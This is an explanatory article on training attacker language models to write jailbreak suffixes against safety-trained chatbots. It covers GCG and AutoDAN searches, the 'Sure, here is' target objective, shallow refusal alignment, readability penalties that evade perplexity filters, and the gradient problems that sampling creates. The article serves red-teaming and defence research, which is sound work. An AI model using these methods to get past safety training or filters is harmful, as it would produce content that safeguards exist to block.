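# Adversarial prompter models: how attacker language models are trained to write jailbreak suffixes when sampling blocks the gradient

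## What is an adversarial prompter, and why train one?

An adversarial prompter is a language model trained to add text to a request so that a second language model, the target model, answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The target model's developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests, and its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed while the prompter learns. The added text is usually a suffix, placed at the end of the request. Inputs that get around safety training are called jailbreaks. People wrote the early ones by hand, and from 2023 researchers could use programs to search for them automatically, which took minutes or hours per suffix. A trained prompter writes a new suffix for each request in a second or two. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard example.

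The usual reason for building such an attacker is defensive. In red-teaming, one group plays the adversary so that another can fix the flaws it finds. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, compare ordinary evaluation of a model to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Red-teaming by hand takes a lot of labour. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's manual effort, but even that many cover only what the contributors thought to try.

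In an early case of one language model red-teaming another, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*) used a model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The human-written comparison set held 2,598 questions. Their attacker could ask anything that might provoke a bad reply, whereas an adversarial prompter has to get a particular request answered while keeping it intact. Perez and colleagues also warned that an attacking model has its own biases, so a test that finds no failures covers only the kinds of input that model tends to write.

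A fast attacker model can produce training data as well as test cases. A developer can pair each successful attack with a refusal and fine-tune the target model on the pairs. Such adversarial training is practical for image classifiers because an attack on an image takes as few as one to five gradient computations. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that the leading search-based attack on text takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation. Reducing that computation is a large part of the reason to train a prompter. The same model would be equally useful to a real attacker.

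### Tokens, refusals and the first few words

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At the extreme, greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it.

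A chatbot uses the same mechanism, but its input follows a template. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's text, then a marker, then the model's reply. The user controls only the user's text, and a suffix at the end of it comes just before the marker and the reply.

After pre-training on web text, a language model will continue nearly any text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and adjust it using human feedback on its replies. This safety training is meant partly to make the model refuse harmful requests. The refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and found that 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

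Qi and colleagues argue that safety training acts mostly on these opening tokens. They compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their counterparts without safety training along the text of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed strongly at the first few positions and much less afterwards. They also tested the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training and gave harmful output on 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its replies to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Finally, they started safety-trained models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, and the harmful rate climbed from near zero to over 50% as they inserted more tokens.

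The training process may explain this. People who write example answers for training rarely write one that starts to comply and then refuses. And once a model reliably refuses from the first word, feedback on its own replies rarely covers cases where it has started to comply. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a new defence, still describes safety alignment in current models as concentrated in the first few output tokens.

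### The objective

An attacker therefore does not need to specify the whole harmful answer. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) target only an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For "Write a tutorial on X", the target is "Sure, here is a tutorial on X". A full answer would be a poor target because a request has many acceptable answers, and any particular one may be unlikely. The word "Sure" alone would be too loose a target because a suffix could make the model say it by changing the subject to something harmless.

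Paulus and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a loss, a number to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)=\ell_\phi(y\mid[x,q])+\lambda\,\ell_\eta(q\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $q$ the suffix, $y$ the desired response, and $[x,q]$ the instruction with the suffix attached. The adversarial loss $\ell_\phi$ depends on the target model, which has fixed weights $\phi$. The readability penalty $\ell_\eta$ depends on an ordinary language model with fixed weights $\eta$. $\lambda$ sets how much readability matters relative to success.

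The adversarial loss is the negative log-probability that the target model gives the desired response, with a weight on each token:

$$\ell_\phi(y\mid[x,q])=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{1}{t}\,\log p_\phi(y_t\mid[x,q,y_{<t}])$$

In this sum, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired response, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the total number of tokens. The weight $1/t$ is 1 for the first token, 1/2 for the second, and 1/3 for the third. Paulus and colleagues chose it because the first affirmative tokens strongly influence everything the target model writes next, which fits the findings of Qi and colleagues. In a ten-token response, the first three tokens carry about 63% of the total weight, compared with 30% under equal weighting.

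For example, suppose the desired response has three tokens, and the target model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The loss is about 4.69, nearly all of it from the first token. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged reduces the loss to about 0.78.

The affirmative opening is a proxy for the harmful answer the attacker wants. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that a target model may produce the opening and then refuse, or continue with something harmless. A low loss makes a harmful answer more likely but does not guarantee one.

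### Readability and perplexity

The second term has no weights on its tokens:

$$\ell_\eta(q\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p_\eta(q_t\mid[x,q_{<t}])$$

It is small when an ordinary language model finds the suffix a natural continuation of the instruction. Researchers usually report the same quantity as perplexity, which averages over the length of the suffix and undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q\mid x)=\exp\left(\frac{\ell_\eta(q\mid x)}{|q|}\right)$$

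A perplexity of 12 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 12 equally likely tokens. For a 20-token suffix, the penalty is about 50 at that perplexity and about 230 at a perplexity of 100,000, where the text is gibberish.

Attackers care about perplexity because defenders can filter on it. Jain and colleagues set a threshold at the highest perplexity found among a standard set of plain harmful requests and rejected any prompt above it. Across five target models, the filter stopped nearly every suffix produced by Zou and colleagues' search method. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% in a version that checks the text in short windows, which is too many for a filter that simply blocks. Jain and colleagues think it is more useful as a trigger for further checks. A perplexity filter can't easily detect readable suffixes, which is why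 the objective includes a penalty for unreadable ones.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can lower the loss depends on its access to the target model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none beyond the ability to send queries, with a range of grey-box attacks in between. The terms are narrower in work on prompters. With white-box access, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients, which describe how small changes to the input would affect the loss. With grey-box access, the attacker sees only output probabilities, which are enough to compute the adversarial loss but not its gradient. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the text of the reply.

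The middle case can arise in practice. Verma and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces have a setting for making chosen tokens more or less likely, which attackers can exploit to reveal token probabilities.

White-box attacks are useful even though, as Jain and colleagues observe, anyone who holds the weights could remove the safety training by fine-tuning. According to NIST, these attacks test a system against the worst case. Suffixes can also transfer, so an attacker can find one on an open model and then try it on a closed one. A prompter needs access to the target model mainly during training. Paulus and colleagues train theirs with output probabilities alone, and once trained it can write suffixes without any access to the target.

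### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate. ASR@k is the share of instructions for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it counts instructions, not replies, and it can only rise with k. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of attempts and so has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90. Real instructions differ in difficulty, which greatly affects how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. An attack with a 10% chance on every instruction has a success rate of 10% with one attempt (ASR@1) and 65% with ten (ASR@10). If the attack instead always works on one instruction in ten and never on the rest, both rates are 10%.

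The notation also varies. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a larger k sets a stricter threshold for counting a prompt as a success, so the success rate falls as k grows. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from comparing success rates rest on measurements of different things.

### Searching for one suffix at a time

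The simplest version of the attacker's problem is to take one instruction and find the suffix with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{q}\ \mathcal{L}(x,q,y)$$

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of length 20, which is too many to try them all. Two search methods became the usual baselines for prompters.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues, starts with a suffix of fixed length and improves it by swapping one token at a time. At each step, it computes the gradient of the adversarial loss at every position in the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed there. The estimate assumes small changes, and a token swap is not small, so GCG uses it only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the target model on a random batch from the shortlist to get the true loss for each swap, and keeps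 the best. Jain and colleagues, who used 20-token suffixes and 500 steps, count 513,000 evaluations across two models. GCG needs white-box access, and its output is a jumble of word fragments and punctuation because nothing in its loss rewards natural language. Researchers were still building on GCG in 2026, when TAO-Attack revised its loss and its rule for ranking swaps.

Jain and colleagues added a readability penalty to GCG, but the search could not find suffixes that were both readable and effective, and as the penalty grew the attack soon did worse than the request alone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, attribute this to the fixed-length format, because changing an early word can disrupt the meaning of everything after it. Their method writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time. To choose the next token, it adds two scores for every token in the vocabulary: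 the gradient estimate of its effect on the attack and its log-probability as a continuation of the text so far. It takes the few hundred tokens with the best totals, computes their exact scores with the target model, and samples one. It repeats this at the same position until the top candidate recurs, then moves on to the next.

When grammar leaves only one or two sensible continuations, their log-probabilities are so much higher than the rest that readability dominates the sum of scores. When many words would fit, the attack score decides among them. Against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, the resulting suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with 287,884 for GCG's suffixes and a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. The method takes a lot of computation because, according to Paulus and colleagues, AutoDAN evaluates about 2,048 candidates for every token it adds.

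*AutoDAN* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) describes a different method from the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues. It is a genetic algorithm that starts from jailbreak prompts written by people, recombines their sentences and substitutes words, and keeps the variants with the lowest loss. Readers of comparison tables need to check which method is listed. Paulus and colleagues compare their prompter with the method of Zhu and colleagues, while the AutoDAN entry in TAO-Attack is the genetic algorithm.

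### From one suffix to a model that writes them

Both GCG and the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues can also look for a universal suffix, a single string that works on a whole set $\mathcal{D}$ of instructions and their desired responses:

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)$$

Zou and colleagues do this in stages, starting with one instruction and adding the next whenever the current suffix succeeds on all those already included. A universal suffix can be reused on a new instruction without further search, and suffixes found this way tend to transfer better to other models. But because the string is fixed and has to suit every instruction, it can fit none of them closely. For example, words that follow smoothly from "Write a poem about X" may make no sense after "Explain how Y works".

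A prompter removes that restriction by changing what the search is over. In place of a suffix, the unknown is the set of weights $\theta$ of a model $q_\theta$ that takes in an instruction and puts out a suffix:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathcal{L}(x,q_\theta(x),y)$$

The prompter does not need to see the desired response, because that response is a simple rewording of the instruction ("Write" becomes "Sure, here is"). If training goes well, the prompter produces a suitable suffix even for instructions outside $\mathcal{D}$.

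Paulus and colleagues describe this as amortised optimisation, because the work of training a model on many similar problems is spread over its later uses. Once trained, the model quickly gives an approximate solution to each new problem. Their prompter took a little over 16 hours to train on two A100 graphics processors, against target models of 7 billion parameters, and then needed one to two seconds per suffix. The individual searches took 20 minutes or more each, so training took about as long as fifty searches, assuming comparable hardware. An attacker or tester with a trained prompter can make ten attempts per instruction, as ASR@10 requires, with little extra time, whereas GCG and AutoDAN have to start again for each attempt. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast between slow fine-tuning and rapid generation afterwards in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks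 Against LLMs*, their survey of 17 methods.

A prompter is faster than a search but somewhat less precise. A search refines the suffix for one instruction until the loss stops falling, while a prompter writes it in a single pass, using the same weights for every instruction, and can be expected to do well only on instructions like those in its training set. Paulus and colleagues combined the two by using their trained prompter, instead of the gradient, to propose candidate tokens inside AutoDAN. The search ran about ten times faster, with a similar or better success rate.

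All of this depends on finding good values for $\theta$. The standard way to train a neural network is to follow the loss backwards through every step of the computation and adjust the weights. But the prompter's weights affect the target model's loss through a suffix of sampled tokens, and the gradient does not pass through the sampling.

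## Why can the target model's loss not be differentiated back to the prompter?

Backpropagation works backwards from a loss through a network, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives of successive steps and get a derivative for every weight. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that this is enough only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights. A loss computed from randomly drawn tokens is neither a deterministic nor a differentiable function of the weights.

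### Where the path breaks

For a single token of the suffix, the path from the prompter's weights to the loss has five links:

$$\theta\;\to\;z\;\to\;p\;\to\;q\;\to\;e\;\to\;\mathcal{L}$$

The weights $\theta$, applied to the instruction and the suffix so far, produce a logit $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A logit is a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

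$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Software then draws a token $q$ according to these probabilities. The target model looks up the token's embedding $e$, a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the token inside the model, and computes the loss from $e$ and the rest of the prompt. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) write out a very similar chain for a language model that reads its own output. Drawing the token is the only step in their chain that has no derivative.

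Suppose the prompter writes a suffix one token long, choosing from tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The target model's loss is 3 if the prompter writes A, 2 if it writes B, and 0.5 if it writes C. One way to sample the token is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, each as long as one token's probability, then pick a random number and write the token whose stretch contains it. A gets everything below 0.6, B gets 0.6 to 0.9, and C gets the rest.

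If the random number is 0.42, the token is A and the loss is 3. If a small change in the weights then raises A's probability to 0.601, 0.42 still falls in A's stretch, so the token is still A, the loss is still 3, and the derivative is zero. The token would change only if the random number were at the edge of a stretch, where the loss jumps from one value to another and has no derivative. For a fixed random number, the loss is therefore a step function of the weights, flat almost everywhere. Greedy decoding has the same problem, because the most likely token usually remains the most likely after a small change in the weights.

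Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the path from the loss to the prompter's weights, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. The weights then receive no update, however bad the suffix was.

### The gradients an attacker does have

An attacker with white-box access can still differentiate the target model's loss back to the tokens it reads. Each token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and the embedding is a smooth function of that vector. The gradient of the loss with respect to the vector has one number for every token in the vocabulary. GCG uses this gradient to shortlist token swaps. Zou and colleagues keep 256 replacements for each position and test 512 swaps from the whole shortlist at every step.

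GCG can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens because it edits the suffix directly. Training a prompter means changing its weights, which also requires the derivative of the tokens with respect to those weights, and sampling makes that derivative unavailable. Paulus and colleagues add that even the gradients GCG uses are of limited value, because tokens are discrete and the loss is far from convex.

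The two models may also split text into different tokens. Paulus and colleagues trained prompters based on Llama 2 against Falcon and Pythia, two open models with different vocabularies, so a gradient over the target model's tokens would not correspond to the prompter's tokens. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses both obstacles in order to differentiate a safety score with respect to a model's weights. The score depends on a sampled reply, and the model that judges the reply has a different vocabulary. The method approximates the sampling and adds a matrix that matches identical tokens in the two vocabularies.

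The choice of loss affects how many sampling steps block the gradient. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024), the target model writes a reply and a classifier scores its safety, so the gradient has to pass through the sampling of both the prompt and the reply. The adversarial loss involves no sampled reply, because the attacker fixes the desired response in advance, which leaves only the prompter's sampling to block the gradient.

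Asadulaev and colleagues observe that sampling does not cut every connection inside a transformer, the usual design for language models. The computation at each position uses the model's internal state at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, so a gradient can pass between positions even when the tokens are fixed. There is no such path between the prompter and the target model, because the target receives the suffix's tokens but none of the prompter's internal state. Sampling therefore blocks the entire gradient of the adversarial loss from reaching the prompter.

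They also derive a bound on how much gradient sampling removes at each position, and the bound is small when the model is nearly certain of its next token. This doesn't help much in training a prompter, because when one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the weights rarely alter the suffix, so there is little gradient to lose.

### The average loss does have a gradient

The loss of one draw is a step function, but the average over all possible draws is smooth. In the three-token example, the expected loss is

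$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}=\sum_i p_i\,\mathcal{L}_i=0.6\times 3+0.3\times 2+0.1\times 0.5=2.45$$

The losses 3, 2 and 0.5 are constants here, and the probabilities depend smoothly on the logits. Raising the logit of token $i$ increases its own probability at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers that of every other token $j$ at the rate $p_ip_j$. Adding up the effects on the expected loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(\mathcal{L}_i-\bar{\mathcal{L}})$$

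Gradient descent lowers the logit of a token with an above-average loss, because its gradient is positive, and raises the logit of a token with a below-average loss. The last column below gives the probabilities after one step of size 1, which subtracts each gradient from its logit.

| Token | Probability | Loss | Loss minus 2.45 | Gradient on logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
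| B | 0.3 | 2 | −0.45 | −0.135 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.95 | −0.195 | 0.14 |

The step reduces the expected loss from 2.45 to about 2.28. Because the formula multiplies by $p_i$, the step barely raises the probability of good tokens that the prompter rarely writes. If C had a probability of 0.0001 and the other two tokens kept their proportions, C's gradient would be only about −0.0002, even though C is by far the best choice.

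The average loss has a gradient of 0.33 on A's logit, even though almost every single draw has a derivative of zero, because a small change in the logit makes the loss jump in a few draws. Raising A's logit by 0.01 moves the end of A's stretch of the interval from 0.6 to 0.6024, and the end of B's from 0.9 to 0.9006. Random numbers between 0.6 and 0.6024 now give A instead of B, which adds 1 to the loss. Those between 0.9 and 0.9006 give B instead of C, which adds 1.5. The other 99.7% of draws don't change, so the average rises by 0.0024 × 1 + 0.0006 × 1.5 = 0.0033, which is 0.01 times 0.33.

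Differentiating the loss for each draw and then averaging misses the jumps in the loss and gives zero. Schulman and colleagues state that the derivative and the average can be swapped only if the loss is a continuous function of the weights for every value of the random number. They give a step function as an example where the swap fails.

So why not compute the expected loss exactly and differentiate that? For a one-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, this would be feasible. It would take 32,000 evaluations of the target model for each instruction. A two-token suffix would need about a billion. Paulus and colleagues use suffixes of up to 30 tokens, for which the sum has about $10^{135}$ terms:

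$$32{,}000^{30}\approx 10^{135}$$

The sum cannot be split into 30 smaller sums, because the loss depends on the whole suffix. The value of a first token depends on which tokens follow it, so scoring even one exactly means averaging over every possible continuation. The calculation would also have to be repeated after each update, because the update changes the probabilities.

An attacker can instead use policy gradients, which estimate the sum from a sample of suffixes. This can be hard when a good token is rarely sampled. In the three-token example, with C at a probability of 0.0001, most samples of a thousand draws would contain no C, so the estimate would not show that a better token exists.

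### The same obstacle in earlier text generators

Researchers working on text generation had found that sampling blocks the gradient years before anyone trained a prompter. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates whether each sample is real or generated. The generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output, which runs back through the sample into the generator's weights. A prompter and its target model form a similar pair, except that the target model's weights stay fixed.

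GANs soon produced convincing images. Pixel brightness is a number, so a generator can make a pixel slightly lighter if that would look more realistic. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow writes that the framework's only real requirement on the generator is that it be differentiable, and that this rules out discrete outputs such as one-hot words. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain that the gradient describes a slight change that would make the output more realistic, but a limited vocabulary probably has no token that matches that change. In *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues (2017) likewise write that ordinary GANs fail on discrete data because they rely on samples that are fully differentiable with respect to the generator's parameters.

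Goodfellow's tutorial lists three possible ways to train a generator when sampling blocks the gradient. One is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Another is Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of the sampling step. The third is to have the generator produce continuous values, such as word embeddings, that a later step decodes into words. Yu and colleagues used policy gradients, as did Hjelm and colleagues in a different form.

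*SeqGAN* also notes that its discriminator can only judge a finished sequence, which makes partial sequences hard to evaluate. This problem is less serious for prompters because the adversarial loss is defined for a suffix of any length, so an attacker can compute it after every token. An unfinished suffix's score may still be a poor predictor of the finished suffix's score.

*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) avoids the break in the gradient at sampling by giving its discriminator the generator's continuous internal states, so the gradient never has to pass through a token. An attacker cannot copy this because the target model accepts only text.

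### Each token changes the context for the next

Paulus and colleagues argue that training would be difficult even if sampling were differentiable, because the prompter is autoregressive. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next, so an update that changes an early token also changes the input to every later prediction.

They explain this with a simpler task than attacking a model. Suppose the right suffix $q$ for an instruction $x$ is already known, and the prompter only has to learn to write it. One possible loss lets the prompter generate its own text $q_\theta(x)$ and measures, at each position, how likely it was to write the correct next token after its own preceding tokens:

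$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p_\theta\big(q_t\mid[x,\,q_\theta(x)_{<t}]\big)$$

This is the free-running loss. The other option puts the correct preceding tokens in place of the prompter's own:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p_\theta\big(q_t\mid[x,\,q_{<t}]\big)$$

Training on this second loss is called teacher forcing, a term that Lamb and colleagues credit to Williams and Zipser (1989). The two formulas differ only in the tokens they condition on, but they behave very differently in training.

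Suppose the correct suffix is "in the form of a list", but the prompter currently begins with "as a". At the third position, the free-running loss trains it to write "form" after "as a", which leads to nonsense, when the sensible continuation would be "list". If an update then makes the prompter begin with "in", what it learned about text beginning "as a" is no longer relevant. Under teacher forcing, the third position always trains "form" after "in the", because updates can change the prompter's prediction there but not the context.

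Paulus and colleagues compare the prompter to an arm made of segments connected by joints. The joint angles stand for the chosen tokens and the goal position for the correct suffix. Turning one joint swings every segment beyond it, so if each joint turns to bring its own segment to the right orientation, it has to adjust whenever an earlier joint moves. The task becomes trivial if each joint instead moves to its own correct angle, regardless of the others.

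Suppose the first joint of a 30-segment arm is off by 10 degrees and all the others are correct. Every segment then points 10 degrees the wrong way. If each joint turns 10 degrees to correct its own segment, the first segment ends up right, the second overshoots by 10 degrees, and the thirtieth overshoots by 290. If each joint is instead compared with its own correct angle, only the first one moves, which puts the whole arm in place.

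### What continuous outputs would and would not fix

Paulus and colleagues write that gradient descent on the attacker's full objective has stability problems similar to those of the free-running loss, because both involve differentiating through generation. They support this with reasoning and the analogy but offer no experiment. The best place to check the claim is work on models with continuous outputs, where the gradient can run back through every step.

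Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, study systems that repeatedly feed their own state back in as input. By the chain rule, the effect of an early state $s_0$ on a later state $s_n$ is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial s_0}=\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial s_{n-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0}$$

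Thirty factors of 1.2 multiply to about 237, and thirty factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.001. In real networks the factors are matrices, but their product can explode or vanish in the same way. In one test by Metz and colleagues, a neural network controlled a simulated walking robot. The loss varied smoothly with the network's weights when the simulation ran for a few steps, but became extremely sensitive to them when it ran for more. Averaging over random seeds made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Metz and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes better to ignore the derivatives and estimate the gradient from loss values alone, even when the system is fully differentiable.

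The effect also appears at much shorter lengths. *Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics* (2026) trains a model to predict how tissue deforms during simulated brain surgery, using windows of the model's own output that vary in length. The largest gradients were about twice as big with a window of eight steps as with five. Test error was lowest with windows of four and five steps, and higher with both longer windows and pure teacher forcing. So a model can learn from a few steps of its own output, but lengthening the window seems to make it worse well before 30 steps.

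In video generation, researchers often cut the gradient on purpose. Self Forcing trains a video model on frames that the model has generated itself, producing each frame by removing noise in several passes. *Solaris* (2026), which builds a simulated Minecraft world for several players, explains that differentiating through all the passes for every frame would take too much memory. Self Forcing therefore sends gradients only through the last pass it runs for each frame, and its original version also blocks them from reaching the stored record of earlier frames. As a result, according to *Connected Self Forcing* (2026), each chunk of video is trained for its own quality and gets no signal about how well it serves as context for what follows. That paper restores part of the signal but does not pass gradients all the way back through earlier rounds of generation.

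These systems are very different from a prompter writing a 30-token suffix, and the results don't show how large a prompter's gradients would be. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), free-running gradients are prohibitively noisy early in training, when a model's predictions are still close to random. This common complaint applies less to prompters, because they normally start as pre-trained language models and their first suffixes are already fluent. Still, the results support Paulus and colleagues' main point that instability through repeated generation is a separate problem that does not depend on tokens being discrete.

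Wichers and colleagues get around this problem by making a strong assumption. In one version of their method, they fine-tune a language model to write the prompts but do not send gradients back through its successive decoding steps. They acknowledge that this treats each prompt token as having no effect on later tokens.

### What teacher forcing costs

Teacher forcing, the standard way to train language models, is stable and fast. *Controllable AI* notes that all the correct tokens are available at once, so a computer can process every position in parallel without waiting for the model to generate anything.

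Its known weakness is exposure bias, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) defines as the mismatch between training on reference text and, in use, continuing from the model's own predictions. Once the model departs from the reference, it may be in a context that training never covered. Lamb and colleagues describe how small errors then compound. If a prompter had a 2% chance of making an error at each token, about 45% of its 30-token suffixes would contain at least one.

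Lamb and colleagues' experiments suggest that exposure bias matters most for long sequences. Their method trains a model so that its internal states look the same whether it is processing correct text or its own output. When they modelled text character by character, in sequences of 500 characters, the method improved the score slightly, from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character. When they modelled the same dataset word by word, they saw no difference from teacher forcing. A suffix of 30 tokens is short, so exposure bias is probably a smaller problem for a prompter than unstable gradients. A suffix that differs from the reference may also still work, since many different suffixes can succeed on the same instruction.

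Some methods reduce exposure bias while keeping some of the stability. Scheduled sampling starts with correct tokens and gradually mixes in the model's own. Lamb and colleagues note that it can fail to converge to the right model even with unlimited data, because the reference text may no longer be the right continuation of what the model has written, as with "form" after "as a". In on-policy distillation, a more recent method, the learner writes the text and a stronger model supplies the target for each next token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* uses it to recover reasoning ability in heavily compressed models.

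The larger difficulty for an attacker is that teacher forcing requires a correct suffix for every instruction, and the attacker starts with none. The loss can only be used to score suffixes that have already been proposed. Alternating optimisation therefore searches for good suffixes first, then trains the prompter to imitate them. Gumbel-softmax keeps the original end-to-end objective and makes sampling differentiable, but the gradient must still pass back through up to 30 rounds of generation.

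## Can sampling be replaced by something differentiable?

Gumbel-softmax replaces the random draw of a token with a calculation whose result changes gradually as the prompter's weights change. Jang, Gu and Poole named the method in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), and another group independently described it in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016).

### From a random draw to a weighted mix

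The method starts from a way of drawing a token that uses a separate random number for each token in the vocabulary instead of one for the whole vocabulary. For each token $i$, the software picks a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, converts it to $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and adds that to the token's logit $z_i$. It then chooses the token with the highest total. The noise $g_i$ follows a Gumbel distribution, so the probability of choosing each token is exactly its softmax probability $p_i$.

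This works because $-\log u_i$ behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. The token with the highest total has the smallest value of $-\log u_i$ divided by $p_i$, as if each token had an alarm that rings at a rate of $p_i$ and the first to ring picked the token. In the three-token example, the alarms for A, B and C ring at rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so A's rings first 60% of the time.

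The randomness now comes from numbers that do not depend on the prompter's weights. The only step without a useful derivative is picking the winner, and Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax:

$$\tilde q_i=\frac{e^{(z_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The result is a list of weights that add up to 1, often called a soft token. The number $\tau$ is a temperature. In place of one token's embedding, the target model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings in its vocabulary:

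$$\tilde e=\sum_i \tilde q_i\,e_i$$

Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. B then wins the draw, and the soft token depends on the temperature as follows.

| Token | Log-probability | Noise | Total | Weight at τ = 5 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | 0.37 | −0.14 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| B | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
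| C | −2.30 | 0.09 | −2.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Every step from the prompter's weights to the adversarial loss is now smooth, so backpropagation works. After training, the attacker hardens each soft token by replacing it with a real one, usually the token with the largest weight.

### The choice of temperature

The temperature never changes which token has the largest weight, only how much of the others gets mixed in. A low temperature gives something close to a real token, but the gradients become erratic. The derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own logit is

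$$\frac{\partial \tilde q_i}{\partial z_i}=\frac{\tilde q_i(1-\tilde q_i)}{\tau}$$

For B in the table, this derivative is 0.24 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at 0.1. At 0.01 it is practically zero, because B has all the weight, but if two tokens had tied, it would be 25. So at low temperatures most draws contribute almost nothing and a few near-ties contribute a great deal, which makes a training step based on a handful of draws mostly noise. At high temperatures the gradients are steady, but they are gradients of the loss on a weighted mix of tokens, which nobody can type.

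Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it during training to a small value above zero. They found that many schedules worked, and one of their tasks needed no schedule. In that task, a network completed the lower half of a handwritten digit, using 20 discrete variables with ten options each. Gumbel-softmax reached an error of 59.0, compared with 73.1 for the basic policy-gradient method. A suffix has a similar number of variables but tens of thousands of options for each.

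### A mix of tokens is not a token

*The Concrete Distribution* describes the gradients as unbiased for the smoothed loss but biased for the original one. With enough draws, they give a direction that improves soft tokens but may not improve real ones. The target model's training used only embeddings of real tokens, so it doesn't determine how the model responds to an average of several.

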